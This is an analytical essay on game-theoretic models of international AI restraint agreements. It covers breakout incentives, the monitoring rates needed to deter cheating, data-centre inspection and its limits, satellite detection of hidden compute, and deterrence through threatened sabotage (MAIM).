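The length of a race can deter countries from starting it. If each country gets 1 in every round for k rounds and then has an even chance of dominating, the race is worth 1 + 4δᵏ. This falls below 3 if the race lasts at least four rounds at δ = 0.8, or at least fourteen at δ = 0.95. Patient countries mind the delay less, so deterring them takes a longer race.

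Catastrophe is another. Suppose a race that ended at once would destroy both countries with probability d. If destruction is worth 0, the same as being dominated, the race is worth 5(1 − d). The race is then worse than restraint only if d exceeds 40%, and the race's value falls to 1 only when d reaches 80%. If destruction is worth −10, the race is worth 5 − 15d, and the thresholds are about 13% and 27%.

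A government might also care more about losing than about winning. If being dominated were worth −8 instead of 0, an even chance of dominating or being dominated would be worth 1, without subtracting anything else. But a government this afraid of losing has more reason to break out first if it suspects its rival of cheating.

The value assigned to the race therefore needs justification. Assuming P = 1 means assuming that racing is slow, dangerous or frightening. If dominance is easy to win and pleasant to have, the threat of a race deters nobody, even when the breakout is still far from complete.

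### Breakouts that take several steps

The parity game also assumes that a country can become dominant in one move. Suppose instead that dominance requires a lead of three steps, and that a country can take only one step per round. A takes the first step and gets 5. B sees this and takes a step every round after that. If A keeps advancing, its lead stays at one step, which is too small for dominance, and it gets 1 per round. This is the ordinary game again, and restraint is possible whenever δ is at least 0.5. But if B needs three rounds to notice, A becomes dominant before the punishment starts.

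Something similar could happen if countries can respond quickly. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, studied games in which the rounds become shorter while the situation keeps changing at the same pace. The players get many chances to react before the situation changes, though they don't become more patient. They proved a folk theorem for these games, in which what the players can achieve typically depends on where they start. A breakout that takes months, between rivals who can respond within days, would be much like these games.

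For this to work, B's response must stop the lead from growing. That is less likely if A's first step is automated AI research, because the improved system might let A take its second step faster than B takes its first. The first step might also improve A's odds in the race that follows. If A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, the lottery is worth 7 to it before costs, and the costs must be much larger to deter it.

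The height of the agreed ceiling matters for the same reason. A ceiling just below automated AI research may leave only one step before a decisive lead, while a lower ceiling could leave several.

*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) analyses a related problem in which cooperation is irreversible. Two players choose how much to cooperate in each round, and neither can ever reduce its level. A player therefore can't punish a cheat by withdrawing cooperation it has already given, and can only refuse to increase its own.

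If both players moved straight to full cooperation, neither would have anything left to withhold, so each would prefer to let the other go first. They have to move in small steps instead. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, where full cooperation is 1 and δ is 0.8, the best path starts at 0.4, goes to 0.5 and then about 0.56, and keeps rising towards 0.8 without reaching it. When payoffs change smoothly, as they do here, the path stops short of full cooperation however patient the players are. Near full cooperation, a further joint increase brings almost no benefit, but each player still gains by withholding its own contribution.

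Lockwood and Thomas suggest disarmament as an application, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed. Countries that agreed to dismantle AI data centres might face the same problem and do better to dismantle them a few at a time. In a breakout, the irreversible step is the defection rather than the cooperation. But in both cases, countries need to keep something in reserve to respond to the next move.

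### Why arms races need accumulating stocks

In an ordinary repeated game, nothing that countries build in one round carries over to the next. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that this omits the persistence of stocks of weapons and knowledge, which is essential to arms races. One-shot models are also flawed because they leave no room for retaliation.

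The value of an addition to the stock also varies. When two countries have a hundred ships each, one more ship matters less than it would if they had one each. In a race to build the first nuclear weapon, by contrast, almost having one is worth very little. Stafford and Trager think AI resembles both cases, because ordinary advances bring immediate benefits and crossing a threshold might bring a huge one.

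In the model, two countries accumulate AI knowledge, and one starts with a lead. Research in any round may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both countries. Each new discovery by the leading country has a fixed chance of being transformative AI, so neither country knows how far away it is. Once either country develops it, neither can act again. The winner receives a positive payoff in every later round, and the loser receives a negative one.

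The model therefore has a permanent ending much like the one in the parity game, yet the threat of retaliation can still support a deal. The leader shares some of its older discoveries, and in return the laggard does no research. If either cheats, both return to racing. The deal can work because cheating once is unlikely to win the game, and the laggard is close enough that a race would hurt the leader.

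Whether the deal holds depends on the size of the gap. In one numerical example, both countries keep the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, and at three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing because it expects to win anyway. If losing is only a quarter as bad, the leader breaks the deal at every gap. Higher stakes can help sustain the deal in this model because they make a leader with a close rival more anxious to avoid a race.

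Stafford and Trager also consider paying the laggard to stay out of the race. This sometimes works, but the leader's advantage grows while it pays, and the laggard may eventually fall too far behind to race. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to the leader that its threat to race still gives the leader a reason to pay.

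They find that some deals hold even if the laggard can do research in secret, particularly when transformative AI is probably many rounds away or accidents would do serious harm. Those conditions are least likely to be met when AI is just short of automating AI research.

Under their deal, the leader carries on towards transformative AI and the laggard accepts coming second, so it also isn't a full restraint agreement. Two countries that both stop at a ceiling would need another way to maintain the threat of retaliation, such as keeping chips, trained staff and up-to-date methods that either could use to resume work quickly if the other cheated.

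## The case for inspection and a timely restart

Supporters of inspection want the punishment to come before a breakout succeeds. If a country discovers its rival's secret advance early and is ready to restart its own programme, it can race openly and deny the rival the advantage it broke the agreement to gain.

A restart must come within the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which a response can no longer undo it. Suppose a breakout takes twelve months to become decisive. If inspectors find it after five months and the other side needs two more to restart, the response comes with five months to spare. If they find it after eleven months, the response comes a month too late.

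In the running example, certain dominance made a breakout worth more than restraint at every level of patience. Suppose instead that B discovers A's breakout in time with probability p. A gets T = 5 in the first round either way. After that, A gets 1 per round if B has restarted in time and 10 per round if it hasn't. Restraint is at least as good for A when

5(1 − δ) + δ[p + 10(1 − p)] ≤ 3

which means that p must be at least (2 + 5δ)/(9δ). That is 83% when δ = 0.8 and 79% when δ = 0.95. At δ = 0.5, detection has to be certain, and below that even certain detection isn't enough, just as in the ordinary game. Patience helps the agreement again, because once timely detection is likely enough, the later rounds are on balance a punishment.

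### The rules in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a detailed proposal for an agreement of this kind, but does not predict that it will happen. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its AI chips and the data centres that house them. Inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters.

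Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the rules for chips. Chip factories and companies that buy chips must register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers need permission to resell their chips. Data centres must also register, and pass inspection only if they are very secure against cyberattack. Eventually, the chips would carry cryptographic software that lets either the American or the Chinese government stop them running at any time.

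Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing, without a single global regulator. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and verification would then add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

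Plan A is also meant to limit what a cheat could gain from chips built during the agreement. If the deal breaks down, each side could destroy the other's new compute, either by triggering kill switches or by attacking data centres built in third countries, where an attack is less likely to start a world war. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China might build in Canada. This combines inspection with a form of agreed sabotage, but it still works only if someone notices the breakout in time.

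### How much monitoring deterrence needs

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out how good that monitoring would have to be. The paper models two countries that have agreed to pause, a leader and a follower six months behind. Each can keep the agreement or secretly advance. The payoffs cover the whole outcome, not a single round as in the running example.

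Gan calculates the four payoffs by assuming that survival is worth 1 to a country and full strategic control is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both race, each gets half the control. The table shows how the other assumptions lead to these payoffs.

| What happens to a country | Chance of catastrophe | Share of control | Cost of its programme | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | C = 2.5 |
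| It breaks out and its rival waits | 20% | All | 0.8 | T = 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 40% | Half | 0.8 | P = 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 20% | None | 0.2 | S = 0.6 |

For example, cooperation is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2. But if the other side detects the breakout in time, it gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts, and the cheat also gets only 1.0.

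A breakout is therefore a gamble between 1.0 and 3.2. If the chance of being caught in time is 32%, the gamble is worth about 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. In letters, the chance has to be at least

(T − C)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32

This is the same expression as the threshold for δ in the ordinary repeated game, where δ is the weight a country puts on later punishment. Here the threshold applies to the chance that the punishment comes in time.

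Gan assumes that inspectors discover a breakout at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). Requiring this to be high enough to deter gives

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − P)/(C − P)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. With a 12-month window, m, the rate at which inspectors find a breakout, has to be about 0.032 per month. At that rate, inspectors could deter a breakout even though they would take 31 months on average to find one.

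Inspection that only just met this low requirement would still let an attempted breakout succeed 68% of the time. The agreement would depend on each government preferring not to gamble, because inspectors would usually fail to stop one that did. A government that valued control more than Gan supposes, or that misjudged its chances, might attempt a breakout anyway. In the running example, where dominance is worth ten times as much as a race, the chance of detection has to be 83% at δ = 0.8. Over a 12-month window, that takes nearly five times as many findings per month as the lower requirement.

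Countries will also accept only so much monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Even if both accepted that much, a breakout would have about a 51% chance of success at the start of the pause. Holding that chance below 10% would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, twice what the whole agreement is worth to it.

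### Why the response window shrinks

Gan's title refers to a second difficulty. The window gets shorter even while both sides obey the rules, because the pause freezes capability but countries carry on building data centres. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year, which doubles the speed of research. A country that breaks out in the second year of the pause therefore starts from the same AI system as it would have in the first year, but improves it faster.

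The follower's window is the time it would need to catch up with the paused leader. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at first but slows as the gap closes and there is less left to learn, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. By month 24 of the pause, it needs less than half as long.

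| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The last column shows why the agreement ends. Without an agreement, each country would get 1.0 by racing. Cooperation is still worth slightly more than that in month 18, but less by month 24. Inspectors could still deter a breakout in month 24, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Racing becomes the better choice in month 18.9, when the window falls to 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months.

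A fixed inspection standard would fail for the same reason. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to detect any breakout within a year. If a breakout begins in month 12 and they detect it ten months later, they meet the standard, but the follower has already overtaken the leader, 8.61 months into the breakout.

The date when support ends depends heavily on Gan's inputs. Support ends in month 14.8 if restarting takes one month and in month 10.9 if it takes two. It also ends in month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six. Halving the price of monitoring extends support to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from ever starting.

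The terms of the agreement can also prolong support for it. If both countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes less dangerous and therefore more valuable. In Gan's illustration, this reduces the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and extends support to month 25.5, still far short of the five years Plan A proposes.

Plan A's control over new chips might help more. The window shrinks only because a cheat can use the compute accumulated during the pause, and a working kill switch would take most of it away. But the switch works only on declared chips, and only after someone discovers the breakout. Plan A also pauses at a higher level of AI capability, that of top human experts. In Gan's model, the leader stops when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and as AI improves beyond that point, research becomes up to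 ten times as fast. A breakout from Plan A's level could therefore be much quicker.

### Rivals with equal capability

The leader's head start gives it time to respond, but it has less time when the countries are more alike. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

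If the two countries are equal in capability as well, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so the time needed to catch up is no longer a meaningful measure. Gan asks instead how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, a country running a full-speed programme in secret can gain a decisive lead in six months. The agreement requires a window of at least 6.89 months, so it can't start. If only a twelve-month lead is decisive, the agreement can start and last until month 12.4.

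The result for a six-month lead depends on the price of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be long enough, and the agreement could last about 11 months by Gan's formula.

It also depends on how much compute a country can hide. Gan assumes that the cheating country secretly runs its normal research programme, which would be hard to do in inspected data centres. By the model's rule for compute, a project confined to undeclared chips with 1% of the compute would do research a tenth as fast. It would then need about 28 months to open the same six-month lead at the start of the pause. With a quarter of the compute, it would need about ten months. So if inspectors can keep the hidden share to a few per cent, even equal rivals might have time to respond.

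### The assumptions behind the dates

Gan's paper is a recent preprint, and its dates are illustrative. Gan had no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and control, and also chose the cost of monitoring and the chances of catastrophe. The model assumes that every finding is true and that both sides accept it, so it leaves out false alarms and disputed evidence. It also does not solve for an agreement that the countries renew repeatedly, which could make cooperation easier because they would have more to lose.

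Gan's definition of decisiveness also matters a great deal. Gan treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower overtakes it, even if the follower's lead is temporary. Suppose that, in the model, the follower breaks out at the start of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. If only that achievement were decisive, the breakout would gain the follower nothing. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, perhaps because the follower could turn it into military power before the leader recovers.

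The threat to restart raises a harder problem, because a country will restart only if racing is better than waiting, and that is less likely the more dangerous the race is. Gan took several inputs from an AI Futures Project scenario but chose much milder risks for the main example. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. Waiting is worth more than that if there is any chance of surviving the other side's breakout, so the leader would not restart, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower.

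Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart one becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the baseline price of monitoring, the agreement works only from then until month 10.4. Gan also tries a lower estimate, in which development at full speed has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then restart from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the countries stop paying for inspection after 0.1 months. An agreement can therefore last 18.9 months only if a race is dangerous enough that countries will keep paying to avoid it, but not so dangerous that nobody would restart one.

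### When inspection threatens security

Gan considers only the resources monitoring requires, but the information it reveals may do a country more harm. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this danger is the main reason states have so seldom agreed to limit their arms. In their model, one state can monitor another that might arm in secret. The monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

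Surprisingly, their model also suggests that two states could always make a deal if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, even if one could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, a state knows at once when its rival cheats and responds no more slowly than it would have without an agreement, so the agreement has not made it more vulnerable. As long as neither cheats, both save the cost of an arms race.

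If this carries over to AI, a decisive breakout doesn't by itself rule out an enforceable agreement. But the result assumes that a deal doesn't slow the response. An AI developer that has paused may need weeks to restart experiments that would already have been running in an open race. In Gan's example, a one-month delay makes support end about four months earlier.

Coe and Vaynman find the conflict between transparency and security in three sets of negotiations. After the Gulf War, Iraq suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining inspections could not convince the world that the weapons were gone, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

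Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, too, most of the superpowers' agreements limited weapons that each side could monitor by itself. They agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where both thought the security risk was small, as with the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

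Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be milder when a state has only a few large sites to inspect and keeps few other secrets there. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs fits this description, because reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. Turning the material into bombs is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at many military bases and disguise as ordinary explosives testing, so a ban on that work does not fit.

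AI has something in common with both. Frontier training happens in a limited number of very large data centres, so inspectors would know where to look. But those data centres also hold the industry's most valuable secrets, including model weights, training methods and users' data, and some may do military work. An inspector who copied the weights would give the rival a better AI system, which the agreement is meant to prevent. Research on new training methods is more like making the bomb, because a small team can do it in an ordinary office.

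In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the further difficulty that states want to restrict a technology's military use without giving up its civilian use. An AI agreement faces this difficulty within a single data center, because the same chips could serve customers during the day and train a forbidden model at night.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists the conflict between transparency and security among the main challenges of verification. It also cites the difficulty of proving a negative, since a country can show inspectors a compliant data centre but cannot as easily show that it has no others. The report still concludes that verification may be workable.

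### Making inspection narrower

One reply to Coe and Vaynman is that inspectors don't need to see everything in a data centre. To verify an AI agreement, they mainly need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an approved one, and the chips' pattern of activity might show this without revealing the model.

Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous updates. Answering users' questions takes much less communication between groups of chips. A data centre could therefore limit the connections between its racks, which would make training very slow but still allow ordinary use. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and the limits on them, but the owner could keep the model's weights secret. But researchers are developing training methods that need less communication, so a limit that works now might not work in a few years.

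Another method is to record the traffic and check a random sample of it. A server inside the data centre would repeat selected computations with the approved model and check whether it got the same answers. Even if the server checked only one computation in a million, someone who ran three million forbidden ones would have about a 95% chance of being caught. The owner could keep the server on the premises and tightly restrict what it sends out, so that inspectors learned little more than whether the answers matched.

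However, network taps, the devices that would intercept the traffic for recording, are effective only if they catch all or almost all of it, according to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. A data centre's owner might try to get around the taps with a side channel, which sends information by an unintended route, such as small changes in how much power a machine uses. The owner knows the building much better than the inspectors do, so the inspectors would have to design defences against tricks they haven't seen.

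Plan A would instead make research much more open. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea, partly because researchers could learn which developments are dangerous and stop them. Publishing methods would also leave inspectors fewer secrets to steal, but it would probably help a follower catch up. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and speeding diffusion up would shorten it. So openness makes a hidden project easier to recognise but may leave less time to respond to it. The leader would also have to give away part of its advantage before knowing whether the agreement would last.

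Less intrusive inspection would reveal fewer secrets. Cheaper inspection would also help, since in Gan's example lowering the cost of monitoring extends the agreement more than any other change.

### Evidence on finding hidden projects

Large data centres are hard to hide, and outsiders already find them with public information. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch AI finds them. At one site, Epoch estimated the computing capacity from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite and aerial pictures of cooling equipment. Chips give off heat in proportion to the power they use, so the size of the cooling system is a clue to computing capacity even when the chips can't be seen.

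The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested satellite images on the AI company xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and on a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The images sometimes contradicted the companies' announcements, so inspectors could not rely on declarations, permits and official timetables alone. It recommends using satellite imagery alongside other methods of verification.

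Both projects studied companies that had announced their buildings and had little reason to disguise them. A state planning a breakout could put its chips underground or spread them among ordinary data centres, and it would keep its turbine permits secret. Satellite pictures could help inspectors find an undeclared site, but they reveal more about a building's computing capacity than about what its chips are doing, so they wouldn't help inspectors find a forbidden training run inside a declared site.

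Counting chips might be more reliable than searching for buildings, because only a few factories can make the most advanced chips and developers are learning to train a single model across several sites. But the count would have to include chips sold before the agreement, and nobody knows where all of those are. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Epoch AI is still uncertain how much smuggling has gone undetected and what share of the missing chips reached China. An inspector who starts with an incomplete inventory can't tell whether a country hid chips years earlier.

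The size of that stock determines how dangerous a covert project would be. Rodriguez and Cox report Plan A's conclusion that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. During a full pause, though, the open projects would not be advancing, and a slow covert one would eventually pass them. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project describes its modelling of covert projects as its current best guess. Many members of the team had different intuitions, and they remain substantially uncertain.

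The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would be hard to check, because hidden research is harder to find than hidden training and satellites cannot detect new ideas. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about how much this matters. One expected researchers to discover a learning algorithm so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which rules for large data centres would not prevent. Another thought this unlikely, because about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute to run them.

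A third commenter asked what would happen if both governments knew of such an algorithm. Each could then run it secretly on a small number of chips, and neither could tell whether the other had. Inspection could no longer warn of a breakout, and the agreement would survive only if each government feared the technology enough to leave it alone.

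## The case for threatened sabotage

If a country discovers a rival's breakout and doubts that it could restart its own programme and catch up, it could disable the rival's project instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this option, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that any great power would act to stop a rival from approaching dominance, so a state that seeks dominance must assume that others will sabotage its attempt. States that assume this have little reason to try.

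A saboteur acts while it can still do damage, unlike a country that retaliates after a decisive breakout. Strategists call the threat of sabotage deterrence by denial, because it makes a state hold back by convincing it that it would fail. Deterrence by punishment relies instead on the state expecting retaliation to outweigh the gains from success.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally contrasts a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. In a nuclear standoff, a country can wait because its rival fears a second strike, and the more destructive a war would be, the larger the prize needed to justify striking first. In the paper's model of the race, the country that comes second has no second strike, so waiting does not make it any safer.

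### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible measures on an escalation ladder, from covert interference through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on facilities to hostilities beyond AI. Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that the attacker may not know which measures work until it tries them.

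In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, which is also the point where a restraint agreement would probably halt development. They argue that frontier projects are easy targets for a capable state. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and their best chips come through fragile supply chains.

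The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja think critics take the comparison too far. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which are preemptive. The threat therefore doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because a government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it. They also hold MAIM to a lower standard than nuclear deterrence, since it only has to work for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify.

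In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is a prediction that states will sabotage dangerous projects. The second is a recommendation to make a regime of threatened sabotage more stable through talks about which projects would provoke an attack, agreed ways to monitor them, and restraint in protecting data centres against sabotage.

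Without such measures, the threat could turn into constant sabotage, as in Root's one-shot game, where both countries attack and end up worse off. MAIM's supporters want states to hold the attacks in reserve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a country in a race tries to slow only its rival, while mutual deterrence slows both.

### Whether a state would carry out the threat

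In the running example, suppose country B discovers that country A is breaking out. With probability q, the attempt will make A permanently dominant and leave B with 0 in every later round. Otherwise they enter a contested race, worth P = 1 per round to each. If B does nothing, its expected payoff is (1 − q)P per round.

B could sabotage the project instead, at a cost of K per round. With probability σ the sabotage works and the countries race. If it doesn't work, B faces the same odds as before. Sabotage is therefore worth

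σP + (1 − σ)(1 − q)P − K

which is more than B gets by doing nothing when

σqP > K

If sabotage works half the time and a breakout has a 90% chance of being decisive, then σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, so K must be below 0.45.

K has to include the attack itself, A's reprisals and the risk of war. The risk of war alone could make K too large. If B considers a nuclear war 100 points a round worse than its other prospects, even a 0.45% chance of causing one adds 0.45 to K, which is the entire allowance.

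A loss that B bears only once matters less if B is patient, because spreading it over all later rounds multiplies it by (1 − δ). B could accept a one-off loss of 2.25 when δ = 0.8, and of 9 when δ = 0.95. Patience makes a decisive breakout more tempting to A, but it also makes B more willing to accept a loss to stop it.

B's willingness to sabotage also depends on how bad domination would be. If domination were worth −8 to B instead of 0, B would carry out sabotage at any cost below 0.5 × 0.9 × 9 = 4.05, and would therefore accept nine times the risk of war. If B expected successful sabotage to bring both countries back to the agreement, it would be saving a payoff of 3 instead of 1, and the original limit would rise from 0.45 to 1.45.

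### Whether the threat would stop a breakout

Even if A is certain that B will attack, A may still think a breakout is worth trying. If B attacks after the first round, the attempt is worth

5(1 − δ) + δ[1 + 9q(1 − σ)]

to A, where 9 is the difference between dominating and racing. With δ = 0.8, q = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, that comes to 5.04, well above the 3 that A gets from restraint. B's threat is credible if K is below 0.45, but it doesn't deter A. To deter A, sabotage would have to work about 81% of the time.

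The table gives the success rate needed for other values of q, still with δ = 0.8, and the largest loss that B would accept to carry out an attack with that success rate.

| Chance that a breakout is decisive (q) | Success rate needed to deter A | B attacks only if K is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 83% | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 0.13 |

If a government doubts that a breakout would be decisive, it is less tempted to attempt one, so sabotage can be less reliable and still deter it. But a rival that shares this doubt is also less willing to attack, because it might survive the breakout anyway. The threat of sabotage is most credible when governments are sure that a breakout would be decisive, which is also when they are most tempted to attempt one.

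B could also attack for fear that a rival would lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a country that automated its AI research would alarm even its allies, because they too would suffer if it lost control of the result. A government with this fear might sabotage a project even if it didn't expect the project to make anyone dominant.

Abecassis considers the success rate of sabotage the weak point of the scheme. Developers monitor large training runs closely and can restore the last good version after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects down. He acknowledges that the sample is limited, and the results of such games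 depend heavily on the designers' assumptions.

If sabotage only delays a project, B has to keep attacking. Even if each attack had a 90% chance of success, B would have only a 59% chance of stopping five attempts in a row.

B could make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening to damage other things that A values. At σ = 0.5, this damage would have to reduce A's payoff by a further 2.04 per round on average to make restraint the better choice for A. Abecassis warns that MAIM would then depend on punishment, which would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

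Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised a related objection. A country that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails or never happens.

How strong this objection is depends on what the other side does. In the running example, stopping is worth 3 to A if B holds back too, but 0 if B races ahead, in which case A would rather risk being sabotaged. So the country making the threat needs to restrain itself as well. Delaney thinks China would probably offer to do this, since a government worried enough about superintelligence to attack American data centres should also be willing to limit its own work.

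Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a country determined to continue. Such a country would have to spend money on defences that it could otherwise spend on research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. These effects are a reason to expect slower progress, but slower progress is not enough for an agreement to stay below a fixed level of capability.

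### Why promises don't remove the fear

A country close to dominance could try to reassure its rivals by promising not to abuse its position, but nothing would hold it to the promise afterwards. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon identified this commitment problem as one cause of war between rational states. War is destructive, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But a rising state can't bind itself to honour the settlement once it is stronger, so the declining state may start a preventive war while it still has a chance of winning.

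Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) emphasised the size and speed of the shift in power. If the shift is large and fast enough, nothing the rising state can hand over today makes up for what the declining state expects to lose later.

For example, suppose A and B divide 100 a year between them. If B attacks this year, it has an even chance of taking everything for good, but each side loses the equivalent of 10 a year from the war. So B can expect 40 a year from fighting. By next year, A will be so strong that B will have to settle for nothing. The most A can offer for peace is the whole 100 this year, and when δ = 0.8 this is worth the same to B as 20 every year. So B attacks, even though both countries would be better off with 50 each forever. A would promise that split, but would have no reason to keep its promise next year.

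A decisive breakout would be an extreme case of such a shift. Delaney finds it hard to imagine what the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, since the usual international pressure would no longer work. The United States could build the promise into the AI by instructing it not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. But the United States might not want to bind itself this way, and China would need a way to check that the instructions were real and effective.

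A state with a decisive advantage might also suffer serious losses by using it. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes victory almost certain, from an overwhelming one, which also keeps the winner's losses small. If the United States could defeat China only by risking some of its own cities, or would lose valuable trade by trying, China would have more reason to believe that the United States would leave it alone.

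*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not threaten their existence even if AI gave it the power to do so. Even slightly more confidence might be enough to keep an adversary from starting a preventive war. In the running example, with σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, B's limit on K falls from 0.45 to 0.225 if B thinks there is a 50% chance that a dominant A would leave B as well off as in a race.

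That lowers the risk of war, but it also weakens an agreement that depends on the threat of sabotage, because the more convincingly A promises to be gentle, the less it has to fear sabotage if it breaks out.

### Unclear thresholds

To deter a rival, a state has to make clear what would provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A country could automate its research through what strategists call salami slicing, in which no single step is large enough to justify an attack.

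Abecassis adds that a state can't easily set a limit that covers only research ability. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at developing AI, so an ordinary commercial product might exceed the limit. Developers can't reliably predict how capable a model will be, and after training they can improve it with better tools.

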